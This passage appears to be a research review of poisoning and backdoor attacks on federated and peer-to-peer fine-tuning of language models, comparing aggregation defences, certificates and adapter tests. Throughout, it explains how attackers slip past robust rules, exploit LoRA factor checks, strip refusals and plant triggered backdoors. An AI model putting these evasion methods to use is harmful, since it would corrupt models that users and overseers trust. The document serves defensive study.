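The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean would stop this attack. For the second weight, the proposals are four zeros and one −0.08, and both rules return 0. This protection depends on honest contributors agreeing about the weight. In a neural network, most weights affect the output for many kinds of input, so honest proposals usually differ. If the honest proposals were −0.1, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.1, the attacker's −0.08 would move the median to −0.05, although the mean of the honest proposals is 0.

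*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) tested this kind of attack on small image classifiers, with 12 attackers among 51 contributors. The attackers all sent the same update, which they kept within the range of the honest ones. Some honest updates were then farther from the mean than the attackers' update, and the rules tended to discard those honest updates. The attackers didn't need to see anyone else's data, because they could estimate the honest spread from their own. The attack also didn't rely on differences between contributors' data, since all contributors drew their examples from the same source.

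The table gives the results for a backdoor triggered by a small pattern in the corner of an image. Without an attack, accuracy was 96.1% on handwritten digits and 59.6% on photographs. The trimmed mean here is a variant that averages the values nearest the median.

| Rule | ASR, digits | ASR, photographs | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 36.9% | 7.3% | 96.0% | 59.1% |
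| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.7% | 95.3% | 55.6% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 52.5% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 84.3% | 95.3% | 51.9% |

Accuracy on the digits fell by less than a percentage point, which few maintainers would notice. The drop of up to eight points on photographs is easier to notice, but only for someone who knows what accuracy to expect.

Plain averaging did best in this test because it diluted the attackers' small shift among 51 contributors. When Baruch and colleagues let the attackers send larger shifts on the digits, averaging no longer helped, and the attack success rate was 100% while accuracy on normal images was still 95.6%. All the rules they attacked process each round separately. Worker momentum should leave less room for this attack, but only to the extent that differences among honest contributors' updates are random.

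In *Attack of the Tails*, an attacker took part in one round out of ten against defences that included Krum, Multi-Krum, the geometric median, norm clipping and a little added noise. An attacker who altered the weights directly but kept the update small got past all of them. Krum even made the attack stronger, because when it picked the attacker's update, it discarded all the honest ones. Krum did stop attackers who only poisoned their data, and Multi-Krum stopped them on one of two tasks, but norm clipping and the geometric median did not.

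In another test, ten honest contributors also had correctly labelled pictures of the Southwest planes. Their data could have erased the backdoor, but Krum never selected any of their updates, and Multi-Krum did so only occasionally, when several of them appeared in the same round.

### When plain averaging is the better choice

Averaging can also have the better guarantee, if attackers can only corrupt labels. Suppose $f$ of $n$ contributors train honestly on wrong labels, and their gradients are never farther than $A$ from the honest average. The plain average is then off by at most

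$$\frac{f}{n}A$$

If one contributor in ten is of this kind, the error is a tenth of $A$. A robust rule might remove this error but might also discard honest contributors whose data are unusual.

Peng and Li (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, proved that plain averaging does better than leading robust rules against label poisoning if the honest contributors' data differ enough. The error of plain averaging is then of the best possible order. When the data differ greatly, a contributor with wrong labels disturbs the average about as much as an unusual honest contributor does, so filtering helps little.

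In peer-to-peer training, the shape of the network matters as well. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, show that a weighted average can beat robust rules, again with sufficiently different data, in any of three situations:

- Poisoned nodes are a larger share of some honest node's neighbours than of the whole network.
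- The honest nodes would fall into separate groups if the poisoned ones were removed.
- The honest nodes have few links to one another, and some have a high share of poisoned neighbours.

In one example, each of ten nodes had pictures of only one digit, and one node had reversed its labels. On a fan-shaped network, the weighted average was more accurate than all five robust rules tested.

This is a poor reason to choose averaging for an open fine-tuning project. The proofs assume the limit $A$, and as Peng and colleagues point out, no such limit exists if attackers can send any weights or data they like. Contributors who train on their own machines can always alter their weights. The assumption is more plausible if the project trains the model itself and volunteers only label examples it gives them. Peng and colleagues also mainly study attacks that lower accuracy, not backdoors.

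### How many attackers are realistic

Twelve attackers among 51 contributors is a high proportion. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) criticize research on these attacks for often assuming that 20% or more of contributors are malicious. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to reach 25%. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% a realistic maximum for attackers who poison data and 0.01% for those who alter updates. The second limit is lower because altering updates requires breaking into each device.

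With so few attackers, even plain averaging produced working models in the tests, though the attacks did some damage. On handwritten characters, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% with data poisoning by 0.1% of contributors, and to 73.4% with model poisoning by 0.01%. With a robust aggregation rule, attacks by as many as 1% of contributors lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Simple norm clipping did as well as the more elaborate rules.

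These are good arguments for a company with millions of users, but several of their assumptions fail in an open community:

- **Numbers.** One attacker among ten contributors is 10%, which is 100 times the higher of the two limits.
- **Cost.** Shejwalkar and colleagues count the price of buying phones or taking them over. A volunteer already controls the computer that trains their update.
- **Identity.** They assume that the system keeps out fake accounts. An open project may accept anyone with an account on a model hub.
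- **Contracts.** For small groups of banks or hospitals, they expect little model poisoning because the members have contracts and professionally maintained software. Volunteers usually have neither.

Their tests also cover only attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy. Just 8 attackers, 0.01% of the participants, planted a backdoor in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor, so the realistic limit on attackers doesn't rule out a backdoor unless the server has some defence. The objection is much stronger for a consortium of known institutions, where clipping and checks on who may join could well be enough.

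### Certificates that cover backdoors

A certificate is a guarantee about the model's answer to one particular input, which a convergence theorem does not provide. Cao and colleagues obtain one by having the server train many separate models, each with a random group of $k$ contributors, and return the answer that most of the models give. A model whose group contains no attacker can't have learned the attacker's trigger.

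In the worst case, every model with at least one attacker in its group switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two answers' shares of the vote, the leading answer is safe from $f$ attackers when

$$p_1-p_2 > 2\left(1-\frac{\binom{n-f}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right)$$

If 20 of 1,000 contributors are attackers and each model is trained by a group of 10, about 18% of the models have an attacker in their group, so the leading answer needs a lead of about 37 percentage points. This holds for any attack and any trigger. Cao and colleagues also proved that no better limit is possible without further assumptions about how the models train. The follow-up *FLCert* (2022) proves the same for its version.

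In a test on handwritten digits with 500 models and 1,000 contributors, certified accuracy was 88% with 20 attackers, meaning that at least 88% of test answers would be correct whatever the attackers did. It fell to zero at 61 attackers. In a smaller test with phone-sensor data from 30 people, it fell to zero at nine attackers.

A project with ten contributors could train a model for each of the 45 possible pairs. To be certified against one attacker, an answer would then need to lead the vote by 40 percentage points. Against two, it would need a lead of 76 points, and the method can't certify anything against three. Each model would also learn from only two people, which defeats much of the purpose of working together. The guarantee applies to the vote, so users would have to run all 45 models, and they would lose the guarantee if they averaged the models into one.

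*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) certifies a single training run instead. In each round the server averages the updates, limits the length of the resulting weight vector and adds random noise. When someone uses the finished model, the system makes a thousand noisy copies of it and takes a vote of their answers. Under the certificate, a given input gets the same answer as it would have without the backdoor, provided the attackers altered their training examples by less than a certain amount, called the radius.

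Other things being equal, the radius halves if there are twice as many attackers, if each poisons twice the share of their data, or if they scale up their updates twice as much. More noise increases the radius but makes the model less accurate. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reports much larger radii from a newer method. With four attackers among ten contributors, the newer method's radius was 4.6, while CRFL's was below zero and so certified nothing.

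CRFL's proof assumes that the loss is convex, which isn't true of neural networks, and that all attackers attack in the same round. Xie and colleagues sketch an extension to repeated attacks, but their experiments used only logistic regression, a very simple classifier. A radius is also easier to interpret for images, where a faint pattern is a small change, than for text, where a trigger may be a whole word.

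Both methods reduce accuracy. When Shejwalkar and colleagues compared them with plain averaging on photographs held by 1,000 contributors, plain averaging reached 86.6%, the voting method 74.2% and CRFL 64.1%.

### Certificates for language models

Certification is harder for language models because they produce one token at a time, and a change to an early token affects everything that follows. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) adapt the voting method to this. They split the training data into separate shards, fine-tune a model on each, and have the models vote on each token in turn. The proof assumes that one poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of its shard's vote. The winning token is then safe from $k$ poisoned examples if it leads by at least $2k+1$ votes. This method can therefore certify safety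 against at most 249 poisoned examples with 500 shards, and at most nine with 20 shards.

In the largest test, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned a model of about one billion parameters to choose the right software tool for a request. They used LoRA and 500 shards of 100 examples each. For the median request, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 of the 50,000 examples, or 0.5%, to make the model call a different tool. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. But an answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds. Adapting only the last three layers made answering about six times faster, but it reduced accuracy to 54% and the minimum number of poisoned examples for the median request to 163.

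The guarantees for ordinary text were much shorter. With 20 shards and models of one to four billion parameters, simple voting guaranteed that about the first six tokens of a reply would stay the same if one training example was poisoned. With nine poisoned examples, the guarantee covered less than one token on average. Ruling out one specific harmful reply is easier than ruling out any change, and guarantees of this narrower kind covered 20 to 25 tokens with one poisoned example and eight or nine tokens with nine.

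These certificates limit the number of poisoned examples, but a malicious contributor may supply thousands. If those examples were spread across the shards, one person could control every vote. A project could avoid this by putting all of a contributor's data in the same shard. The certificate would then limit the number of malicious contributors instead, and since the proof already assumes that the attacker controls the vote of any poisoned shard, it should cover altered weights too. But a project with ten contributors would have at most ten shards, so it could tolerate at most four attackers, and only if the other models all agreed.

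Ghitu and Wicker still list triggered backdoors as an open problem. In principle, the certificate applies to any prompt, including one with a trigger, but a user would have to compute it for that prompt when it arrives.

Voting may protect better in practice than the certificates guarantee. In another test, an attacker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models bring up particular companies, people or topics. This was far more than the nine poisoned examples covered by the 20-shard certificate. The attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model, but at most 6% of the time when models voted.

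## How the rules performed in fine-tuning language models

The standard aggregation rules have mostly failed in published tests on language models, although Krum and FreqFed worked in one study as long as most contributors' data were clean. Newer filters did better against the attacks their designers tried. LoRA adds another weakness, because a server can check both halves of an adapter and still miss their combined effect.

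### An early test on refusals

*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) reported one of the first such tests. Seven honest contributors fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on ordinary conversations, while three malicious ones trained it to comply with harmful requests. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked three of the ten contributors at random. The attack had no trigger, so it caused a general loss of refusals rather than a backdoor.

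A classifier then judged the model's answers to harmful requests. With one set of honest data, 66% of the answers were safe when nobody attacked. Under plain averaging, the attack cut this to 26% or 11%, depending on which harmful examples the attackers used. Six defences, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, raised the share of safe answers by at most about 5 percentage points in any setting. On a cruder measure based only on searching for set phrases, the largest gain was 15 points, which still left the model far less safe than before the attack.

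Ye and colleagues argue that the two groups' updates look alike because both train the model to answer in detail, honest contributors on ordinary requests and attackers on harmful ones. In a related test with four attackers, the malicious updates did not form a separate group when compared by similarity, and Krum gave two honest contributors a weight of zero.

The design also put the rules at a disadvantage. With three contributors per round, attackers are in the majority in about 18% of rounds by chance. Krum's condition, $n > 2f+2$, allows no attackers when $n=3$. The results are therefore weak evidence of how Krum performs when its assumptions hold, but a small project could easily face the same conditions.

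Ye and colleagues propose keeping the aggregation rule and having the server fine-tune the model after the last round on 1,000 examples of ordinary and harmful requests with suitable answers. This raised the share of safe answers from 26% to 84% when a separate model wrote the examples, and to 73% when the attacked model wrote them. The remedy works because the operator knows which behaviour to restore, which is usually not the case with a backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues also found that part of a backdoor can survive clean training that seems to have removed it.

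### Attackers who agree too much

FedGraph treats close agreement between updates as a warning sign. If attackers' updates are more alike than honest contributors' updates, a rule that looks for unusual updates may discard the honest ones and keep the malicious ones.

In the tests by Chen and colleagues, all ten contributors took part in every round, and each of the four attackers poisoned half of their examples. The mix of short and long texts varied between contributors. The number of training rounds is 20 in the paper's main text but 10 in its appendix. The tests covered three models of about seven billion parameters (from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families), five kinds of trigger and four attack goals.

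The table shows two of those goals on the Llama model, for a trigger made of several words that must all appear.

| Rule | Negative replies, with trigger | Negative replies, without | Harmful compliance, with trigger | Harmful compliance, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 92% | 3% | 44% | 44% |
| FLAME | 84% | 2% | 48% | 40% |
| FreqFed | 94% | 6% | 53% | 44% |
| FedGraph | 0% | 0% | 10% | 1% |

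FLAME and FreqFed did so badly because they mostly excluded honest contributors. In the negative-reply attacks on Llama, FLAME excluded 8% to 31% of the attackers, depending on the trigger, and 40% to 61% of the honest contributors. For the trigger in the table, FreqFed excluded 1% of the attackers and 62% of the honest contributors. This left about four attackers and two honest contributors in a typical FreqFed round, raising the attackers' share of the average from 40% to about 64%. FedGraph excluded at least 92% of the attackers and at most 5% of the honest contributors for every trigger.

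A geometric-median rule did little better than averaging, with an attack success rate (ASR) between 47% and 91%. Adding a lot of random noise to the updates brought the ASR to zero, but the model then wrote nonsense.

### Limits of the FedGraph results

Chen and colleagues state that FedGraph consistently brings the ASR below 10%, but their own results include higher figures for three backdoors that survived the defence. Llama still complied with harmful requests 21% of the time when a date-based trigger was present, compared with 0% without it. Two attacks that made Llama refuse ordinary requests still had ASRs of 15% and 18%, also compared with 0% without the trigger. Each figure comes from about 100 test prompts, so differences of a few points mean little, but these gaps are larger.

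Most of the harmful-compliance tests on all three models show the general loss of refusals described earlier, not a backdoor. When attackers tried to make the model misjudge a sentence's sentiment, the ASR under FedGraph was between 29% and 50%, but the rates were similar without the trigger, probably because many of the test sentences actually had the sentiment the attackers wanted.

Agreement among updates also doesn't always distinguish attackers from honest contributors. Chen and colleagues publish the measurements from two rounds. In one, the four attackers' updates closely matched one another, while no honest update matched any other, as the theory predicts. In the other, all six honest updates also matched one another. FedGraph could still separate the groups because each honest contributor had five close matches and each attacker had only three, and the method keeps a cluster only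 if it contains more than half the contributors. It therefore relies on an honest majority whose members all have similar measurements, whether or not their updates match one another.

FedGraph had more trouble catching a lone attacker, which it excluded in only 30% to 40% of rounds. Attacks by one contributor were also much weaker, with a highest ASR of 37% under plain averaging and 1% under FedGraph. With three attackers and the date-based trigger, FedGraph excluded only 17% of the attackers, and the ASR was 34%, slightly higher than the 31% under plain averaging.

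Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows the defence faces a trade-off. Using fewer malicious contributors or less poison makes detection less likely but weakens the backdoor, and doubling the size of the updates made the model collapse into repetition. They didn't test attackers who deliberately make their updates differ from one another, which seems the natural response to a defence based on agreement between updates. Such attackers are a realistic concern, because the four in Ye and colleagues' study used two different sets of harmful examples and formed no visible group.

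The models in these tests may also have worked poorly. Chen and colleagues report a perplexity of 353 under FedGraph and about 256,000 under plain averaging. A model that gave each of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens an equal probability would score 32,000, so the averaged model apparently did worse than random guessing on the test text. FedGraph's figure is much better but still poor for a seven-billion-parameter model, so the comparison is weak evidence that the defence preserves ordinary performance.

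The extra computation is modest. With 50 contributors, FedGraph lengthened a round by about 20%, from 3.1 to 3.8 seconds. Each contributor took only two training steps in that test, so the percentage increase should be smaller in a real project, where local training takes longer.

### Poison among honest contributors

Contributors can also poison a model without knowing it. They often train on public datasets or text collected from users, where an attacker can plant examples without joining the project. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, tested this with ten contributors who all followed the procedure. The backdoor made the model add a malicious link to its answers when triggered by either an everyday word or a meaningless string.

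When 10% of the training data was poisoned and the poison was spread across every participant's data, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 93% and 99.5% on two models and two sets of questions. Both kinds of trigger worked about equally well. Poisoning 2% of the data was enough for an ASR above 70%.

The attack worked better when the poison was spread across more contributors. When one contributor's data were 10% poisoned and everyone else's were clean, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed below 1%. With four such contributors, it rose above 60%. Those four poisoned 4% of all the data, yet the backdoor was weaker than when all ten contributors had 2% each. Souly and colleagues found that a near-constant number of poisoned examples was enough in single training runs, but that finding can't be applied directly to a federation, because it also matters who holds the examples.

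These contributors are honest by the usual definition, so $f$, the number of dishonest contributors, is zero. The convergence theorems for robust aggregation then guarantee a model that does well on the honest contributors' data. Because those data include the poisoned examples, the model would learn the backdoor even with a perfect aggregation rule.

### The signal-to-noise account

Zhao and colleagues explain the attack by treating the backdoor as a weak signal that averaging strengthens. An affected contributor's update is mostly ordinary learning and random variation, which differ from person to person. It also includes a small push towards the backdoor, in the same direction for every affected contributor.

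Suppose ten contributors each send a push of 0.1 in that direction, along with random variation of about 0.3. The push is hard to see in any single update. Averaging the updates leaves the push at 0.1 but cuts the random variation to about 0.095, so the two are about equal. With 100 contributors, the variation would fall to 0.03. A server that checks updates one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them, even though their average clearly points towards the backdoor.

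To measure this, they take the difference between the mean update of the affected contributors and that of the clean ones, and call its direction $v$. If $\Delta$ is the averaged update and $P_v\Delta$ is the part of it that lies along $v$, the backdoor signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\lVert P_v\Delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\Delta-P_v\Delta\rVert^2}$$

If the averaged update has length 0.3 in the backdoor direction and length 1 in all other directions combined, the ratio of the squared lengths is 0.09. The "noise" in this measure includes the useful learning.

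In the experiments, the ratio rose quickly, peaked and then slowly declined. Once the model has learned the backdoor, poisoned examples no longer produce large gradients, and affected contributors' updates start to look like everyone else's. A server that starts checking only late in training will therefore have less to detect.

The peak in the ratio was highest when half the contributors were affected. Beyond that the ratio fell, although the backdoor didn't weaken. Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall to the measurement, because the few remaining clean contributors make a poor reference. If everyone is affected, as in their main experiment, there is no clean group from which to calculate the ratio. Calculating it also requires knowing who is affected, so it helps explain the attack but can't serve as a defence.

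### Why FreqFed worked in one study and failed in another

Zhao and colleagues varied the number of affected contributors. Krum and FreqFed kept the attack success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half were affected, though they lowered accuracy by one or two points. Both failed when more than half were affected. A third defence, which mixes artificial updates with the real ones before applying a rule such as the median, allowed the attack success rate to rise even when most contributors were clean.

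FreqFed stopped the backdoor in Zhao and colleagues' tests with up to four affected contributors out of ten, but in the FedGraph tests, with four attackers out of ten, the attack success rate (ASR) was 94%. The results most likely differed because the clean updates were less similar in the FedGraph tests. FreqFed keeps the largest group of similar updates. Zhao and colleagues divided their data evenly at random, so the clean contributors produced similar updates and formed the largest group. In the FedGraph tests, the honest contributors' data were uneven, so the four attackers could form the largest group. FreqFed kept nearly all the attackers in those tests and dropped most of the honest contributors, which is consistent with this explanation.

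The attackers in the FedGraph tests also poisoned half their data, compared with a tenth in the other study, and enlarged their updates slightly. Neither study ran FreqFed on the same attack with both even and uneven data, so the explanation remains untested. The FedGraph conditions are probably more realistic for a community project, because volunteers seldom have interchangeable datasets.

### Cleaning the data before training

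The same group followed up with a larger test in *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They poisoned 10% of each of the 25 contributors' data and tried four kinds of trigger on four question datasets. Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FreqFed left the ASR above 90% in 50 of the 64 combinations of rule, trigger and dataset. Plain averaging did so in 13 of 16, so the robust rules made hardly any difference.

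Their own method, ProtegoFed, removes poisoned examples before training starts:

1. Each contributor calculates the gradient that every one of its examples would produce, groups similar gradients, and sends the server the centre of the largest group.
2. The server groups these centres and sends back the centre of the largest group. This step corrects for contributors whose data are mostly poisoned.
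3. Each contributor groups its examples again, with the server's centre included, and trains only on the group that contains it.

ProtegoFed found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples, and the ASR was zero in all 16 tests. The shared centre seems to matter a great deal. When ten contributors each ran an older filter on their own data, it found only 47% to 79% of the poison, and the ASR stayed between 22% and 92%. This was because each contributor had too few examples to show a clear pattern.

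The method protects honest contributors from bad data, but a malicious contributor can skip the filter. The designers suggest adding a server-side rule such as FreqFed to guard against this, which again requires a clean and reasonably similar majority. All the poisoned examples in the test also led to the same added text, which probably made their gradients easier to group. A backdoor with more varied outputs could be harder to find.

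### The gap between LoRA factors and their product

Many systems check and average the LoRA factors $B$ and $A$ separately, which, as shown earlier, isn't the same as averaging their products. The mismatch can cancel out honest participants' updates.

Suppose that $B$ and $A$ are single numbers, and that one honest contributor sends (1, 1) and another sends (−1, −1). Both products $BA$ are 1, so both contributors propose the same change to the model. But the average of each factor is 0, so the averaged adapter changes nothing.

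Checking the two factors separately can also miss an attacker. Suppose two honest contributors send (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both with a product of −1, and an attacker sends (1, 1). Each of the attacker's factors matches one from an honest contributor, so neither check finds anything odd. But the attacker's product is +1, the opposite of the honest contributors' product.

Comparing whole pairs doesn't help in this case, because a rule that favours central updates would choose the attacker's pair. Its squared distance from each honest pair is 4, while the squared distance between the two honest pairs is 8. Comparing the products would reveal the attacker, since the honest products are identical and the attacker's differs from them by 2.

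Such extreme disagreement between honest factors should be rare in federated training, because everyone starts each round from the same $B$ and $A$. It is more likely between adapters that people have trained separately. Still, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, showed that attackers in federated training can degrade the output of several language models without being detected by separate checks on the factors. They note that servers usually avoid checking the product because handling each factor separately is simpler and scales better.

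Checking the product need not be very expensive. For the rank-16 adapter in the earlier example, the full product has 128 times as many numbers as the two factors. But a server can compare two products without writing either of them out, using the identity

$$\langle B_iA_i,\,B_jA_j\rangle = \operatorname{tr}\left((B_i^\top B_j)(A_jA_i^\top)\right)$$

The left-hand side is the sum of the products of matching entries, and tr on the right is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Both matrices in brackets are only 16 by 16. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, comparing one pair of adapters this way takes about 2.1 million multiplications, 16 times as many as comparing the factors directly. The server can use the results to calculate the lengths, distances and cosine similarities of the products, which are all it needs for norm clipping, Krum's scores or the links in FedGraph. The coordinate-wise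 median and trimmed mean still require the full products.

The server must then average the products as well, or the cross terms return. It can do this exactly by placing the contributors' factors side by side in one larger adapter. Ten adapters of rank 16 make one of rank 160, with ten times as many numbers to send back. The adapter grows again each round unless the server compresses it or adds it to the base model. More simply, everyone can use the same fixed $A$ and train only $B$. Averaging $B$ is then the same as averaging the product, but contributors have less freedom in how they change the model.

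These checks address only attacks that exploit the difference between the factors and their product. A malicious product can still pass if it stays within the normal variation among honest ones, and so can an attack that spreads small changes over many layers if the server checks each layer separately.

### Comparing whole updates

CLAIR, a method from May 2026, compares the complete adapted weights instead of the factors. He, Chen and Feng (2026), in *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment*, assume that honest contributors have different $B$ matrices but nearly the same $A$, up to a change of coordinates. The difference between two honest models is then about

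$$W_j - W_k = (B_j-B_k)A$$

Subtracting one contributor's model from another's cancels out the base model, so the server doesn't need a copy of it. CLAIR uses the differences between all pairs of contributors to estimate the directions that $A$ allows, then removes the part of each difference that lies in those directions. Little should remain if both contributors are honest. The server keeps a contributor if little remains in its comparisons with at least half of the others.

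Suppose a model has two weights and the honest changes are all multiples of (1, 0). A contributor who sends (0.3, 0.4) stands out by 0.4 in the second weight. A contributor who sends (5, 0) doesn't stand out at all, however harmful the change, because (5, 0) is also a multiple of (1, 0).

That second case shows the limit of what CLAIR guarantees. He and colleagues proved that without noise, it identifies the honest group exactly, and with noise, it does so with a probability that approaches one as the number of contributors grows. But the proof assumes that every bad contributor differs from the honest ones outside the shared directions. In the worst case, when all the bad contributors behave alike, it also requires an honest majority.

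The tests were small. In simulations where 40% of contributors were bad, CLAIR found 75% to 100% of them on average. In another test, He and colleagues trained a tiny language model, with two attention blocks, to copy sequences of letters. One of the ten contributors had learned a different copying task, and CLAIR identified that contributor every time. When the other nine shared one task, their average accuracy was 78.5% with CLAIR, compared with 62.9% when the server averaged all contributions and 78.3% when each contributor trained alone. CLAIR therefore prevented the damage but improved little on training alone. The bad contributor wasn't trying to hide, and the test didn't include a backdoor.

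A recent server-side defence, described in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026), uses a neural network to look for inconsistencies among groups of LoRA updates instead of only between pairs. On news and question classification with Qwen and Llama models, it raised accuracy by 1.2% and lowered perplexity by 13% compared with existing defences. Accuracy and perplexity measure how well the model performs ordinary tasks under attack. A successful backdoor barely changes that performance, so these results can't show whether the defence would stop one.

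## Training across peers when no one sees or checks everything

FLAME, FreqFed, FedGraph and CLAIR all need a server that receives every update separately, honestly applies the rule for combining them, and deals with a known group of contributors. Open and peer-to-peer projects often don't meet all three conditions. An attacker can join under many names, a peer sees only its neighbours' adapters, and encryption may hide individual updates. Whoever runs the server can also be the attacker. In some projects, contributors don't exchange updates, so a rule for combining them can't be used.

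### Accounts are cheap to create

Because one person can open many accounts, an open project can't easily keep $f$ below $n/2$, as most robust rules require, but it can try to make each extra account require more computation. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a scoring system for training runs that anyone may join. In each round, every account gets its own portion of the training data. A validator, a machine that scores submissions, checks whether the account's update improves the model more on that portion than on randomly chosen data. An account that copies someone else's update should fail this check over time, so an attacker with ten accounts has to do roughly ten accounts' worth of training.

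Gauntlet also pays participants roughly in proportion to the square of their score. If scores were proportional to computing power, someone with ten graphics processors would earn about ten times as much from one strong account as from ten weak ones. This discourages people who want the money from splitting their hardware across accounts, but a saboteur may not care about the money.

In a test run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, participants averaged the 15 highest-scoring updates with equal weight, so an attacker would need 8 of those places for a majority. The cost of getting 8 places depends on the hardware each participant needs. Participants in Covenant-72B, a much larger run that also used Gauntlet, were each expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026), so eight accounts would need at least 64. Training a LoRA adapter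 for a small model may take only one processor, so the same approach would protect a community fine-tuning project much less.

### Hidden updates and dishonest servers

Secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the updates, protects contributors' privacy but disables most robust rules. In the earlier example with four honest values and an attacker's 10, the server would receive only the total, 14.2. Five contributors who each sent 2.84 would produce the same total, so the server couldn't find the median, calculate distances or detect the 10. It could instead collect encrypted totals from small groups and take their median, but then one attacker would corrupt a whole group's total, as in bucketing.

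Hiding updates also has a security benefit, because a server can misuse what it sees. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied a server that follows the agreed procedure in every round, then plants a backdoor in the finished model before releasing it. When a question contained the trigger, the model added an advertisement to its answer. The attack success rate was nearly 100% on medical, mental-health and legal questions, and ordinary answers hardly got worse. An aggregation rule can't prevent this, because the server makes the change after the last aggregation.

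The server in this attack recovered some of the contributors' training text from their individual updates, which helped it keep the backdoor hidden. On medical questions, poisoning the model with invented examples gave an attack success rate of 93% but lowered the quality score of ordinary answers from 7.7 to 4.7 out of ten. With the contributors' own data, the score was 7.5. Secure aggregation, which prevents the server from seeing individual updates, should therefore make such a backdoor harder to hide, though the server could still alter the model.

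If all updates are public, contributors can check the server's work. In Covenant-72B, participants download the selected updates from online storage and calculate the new model themselves, so nobody can quietly substitute a different one. That run could publish its updates because it trained mostly on web text, whereas a hospital's updates might reveal private data. The check covered only pretraining. The Covenant team did the final fine-tuning offline, on 14.8 billion tokens, so participants had to trust the team for that stage.

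### Honest peers as carriers

Peer-to-peer training has no central server, so no single party sees every update. In the network that Biswas and colleagues tested, each node had three neighbours and could compare only four adapters, including its own. That is too few for Krum, which needs at least five to tolerate a single attacker.

Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, model the spread of a backdoor like an epidemic. In each round, honest nodes pick up some of the backdoor from their neighbours, and their own training removes a share $\lambda$ of it. If an attacker adds an amount $u$ per round, then after many rounds the strength of the backdoor at an honest node $d$ links away is at most

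$$\frac{u(1-\lambda)^d}{\lambda}$$

With $u=1$ and $\lambda=0.2$, this limit is 4 for a node next to the attacker and about 2.6 for a node three links away. Distance may therefore give little protection if honest training erases the backdoor slowly. The limit ignores dilution from averaging, which should usually make distant nodes safer than these values suggest.

Biswas and colleagues measured how a backdoor spreads between language models, using 16 nodes and one attacker. The attacker's adapter made the model refuse any request that contained a trigger. After 24 rounds, the average attack success rate among the attacker's neighbours was between 48% and 63%, depending on the model and dataset, although these nodes had never trained on a poisoned example. In the main setting, with a Llama 2 model, the worst-affected honest node averaged 78% over three runs. In one run with a Qwen model, an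 honest node reached 100%. Without an attacker, the refusal rate was about 5%.

In the main setting, the ASR stayed near normal for the first ten to twelve rounds and then rose steeply. Pan and Tang's model has no such delay for the attacker's neighbours. The weights can probably shift partway towards a backdoor before the model's answers change. A group that tested its models halfway through might therefore find nothing wrong, even though honest nodes were already passing the backdoor along.

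### How CHORUS tests an adapter

In CHORUS, a defence by Biswas and colleagues, each node tests the adapters it receives before averaging them. The node prompts each adapter and examines the answers, using its own adapter as a reference, so it doesn't need a large group of adapters to compare.

The probe test builds on ICLScan, a 2025 method for inspecting a single model. Language models tend to imitate examples in their prompts, and a model with a refusal backdoor imitates a refusal more readily than a clean model does. Each test prompt contains two ordinary questions with answers, a third question that includes a randomly chosen word and is answered with a refusal, and finally a new question that includes the same word. The node flags the adapter if the model using it refuses more than 25% of 30 such prompts.

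The chosen word doesn't have to match the attacker's trigger. In an experiment where the nodes had similar data, a backdoored adapter refused 60% of the prompts even when the word was "the", while a clean one refused 7%. The test evidently detects a general tendency to copy refusals.

One node's test can miss a backdoor, so all the nodes that received the same adapter share their scores and decide by majority vote whether it has one. The vote matters most late in training because the attacker's average score fell from 93% in round 3 to 47% in round 24. The score probably fell because the adapter had memorised its own trigger and was less affected by examples in the prompt.

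The movability test looks for a memorised refusal. The node uses similar prompts but replaces the example refusal with a helpful answer, and collects phrases that keep recurring in the adapter's replies. For each phrase $y$, it measures how much more likely the adapter is to produce $y$ after seeing it in the prompt:

$$\Delta(y) = \text{average of }\left[\ell(y\mid\text{shown})-\ell(y\mid\text{not shown})\right]$$

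where $\ell$ is the log-probability per token. Showing the phrase makes a large difference if it is new to the adapter, but very little if the adapter has memorised it. The node calculates $\Delta$ for both the received adapter and its own, and rejects the received one if

$$\frac{\Delta_{received}(y)}{\Delta_{own}(y)} < 0.1$$

In one case, $\Delta$ for the attacker's refusal was 1.07 on an honest adapter, so showing the phrase made each token nearly three times as likely. On the attacker's adapter it was −0.08, so the ratio of the two was −0.07. Stock phrases that every model has learned would also give small values, so the node skips phrases that barely affect its own adapter.

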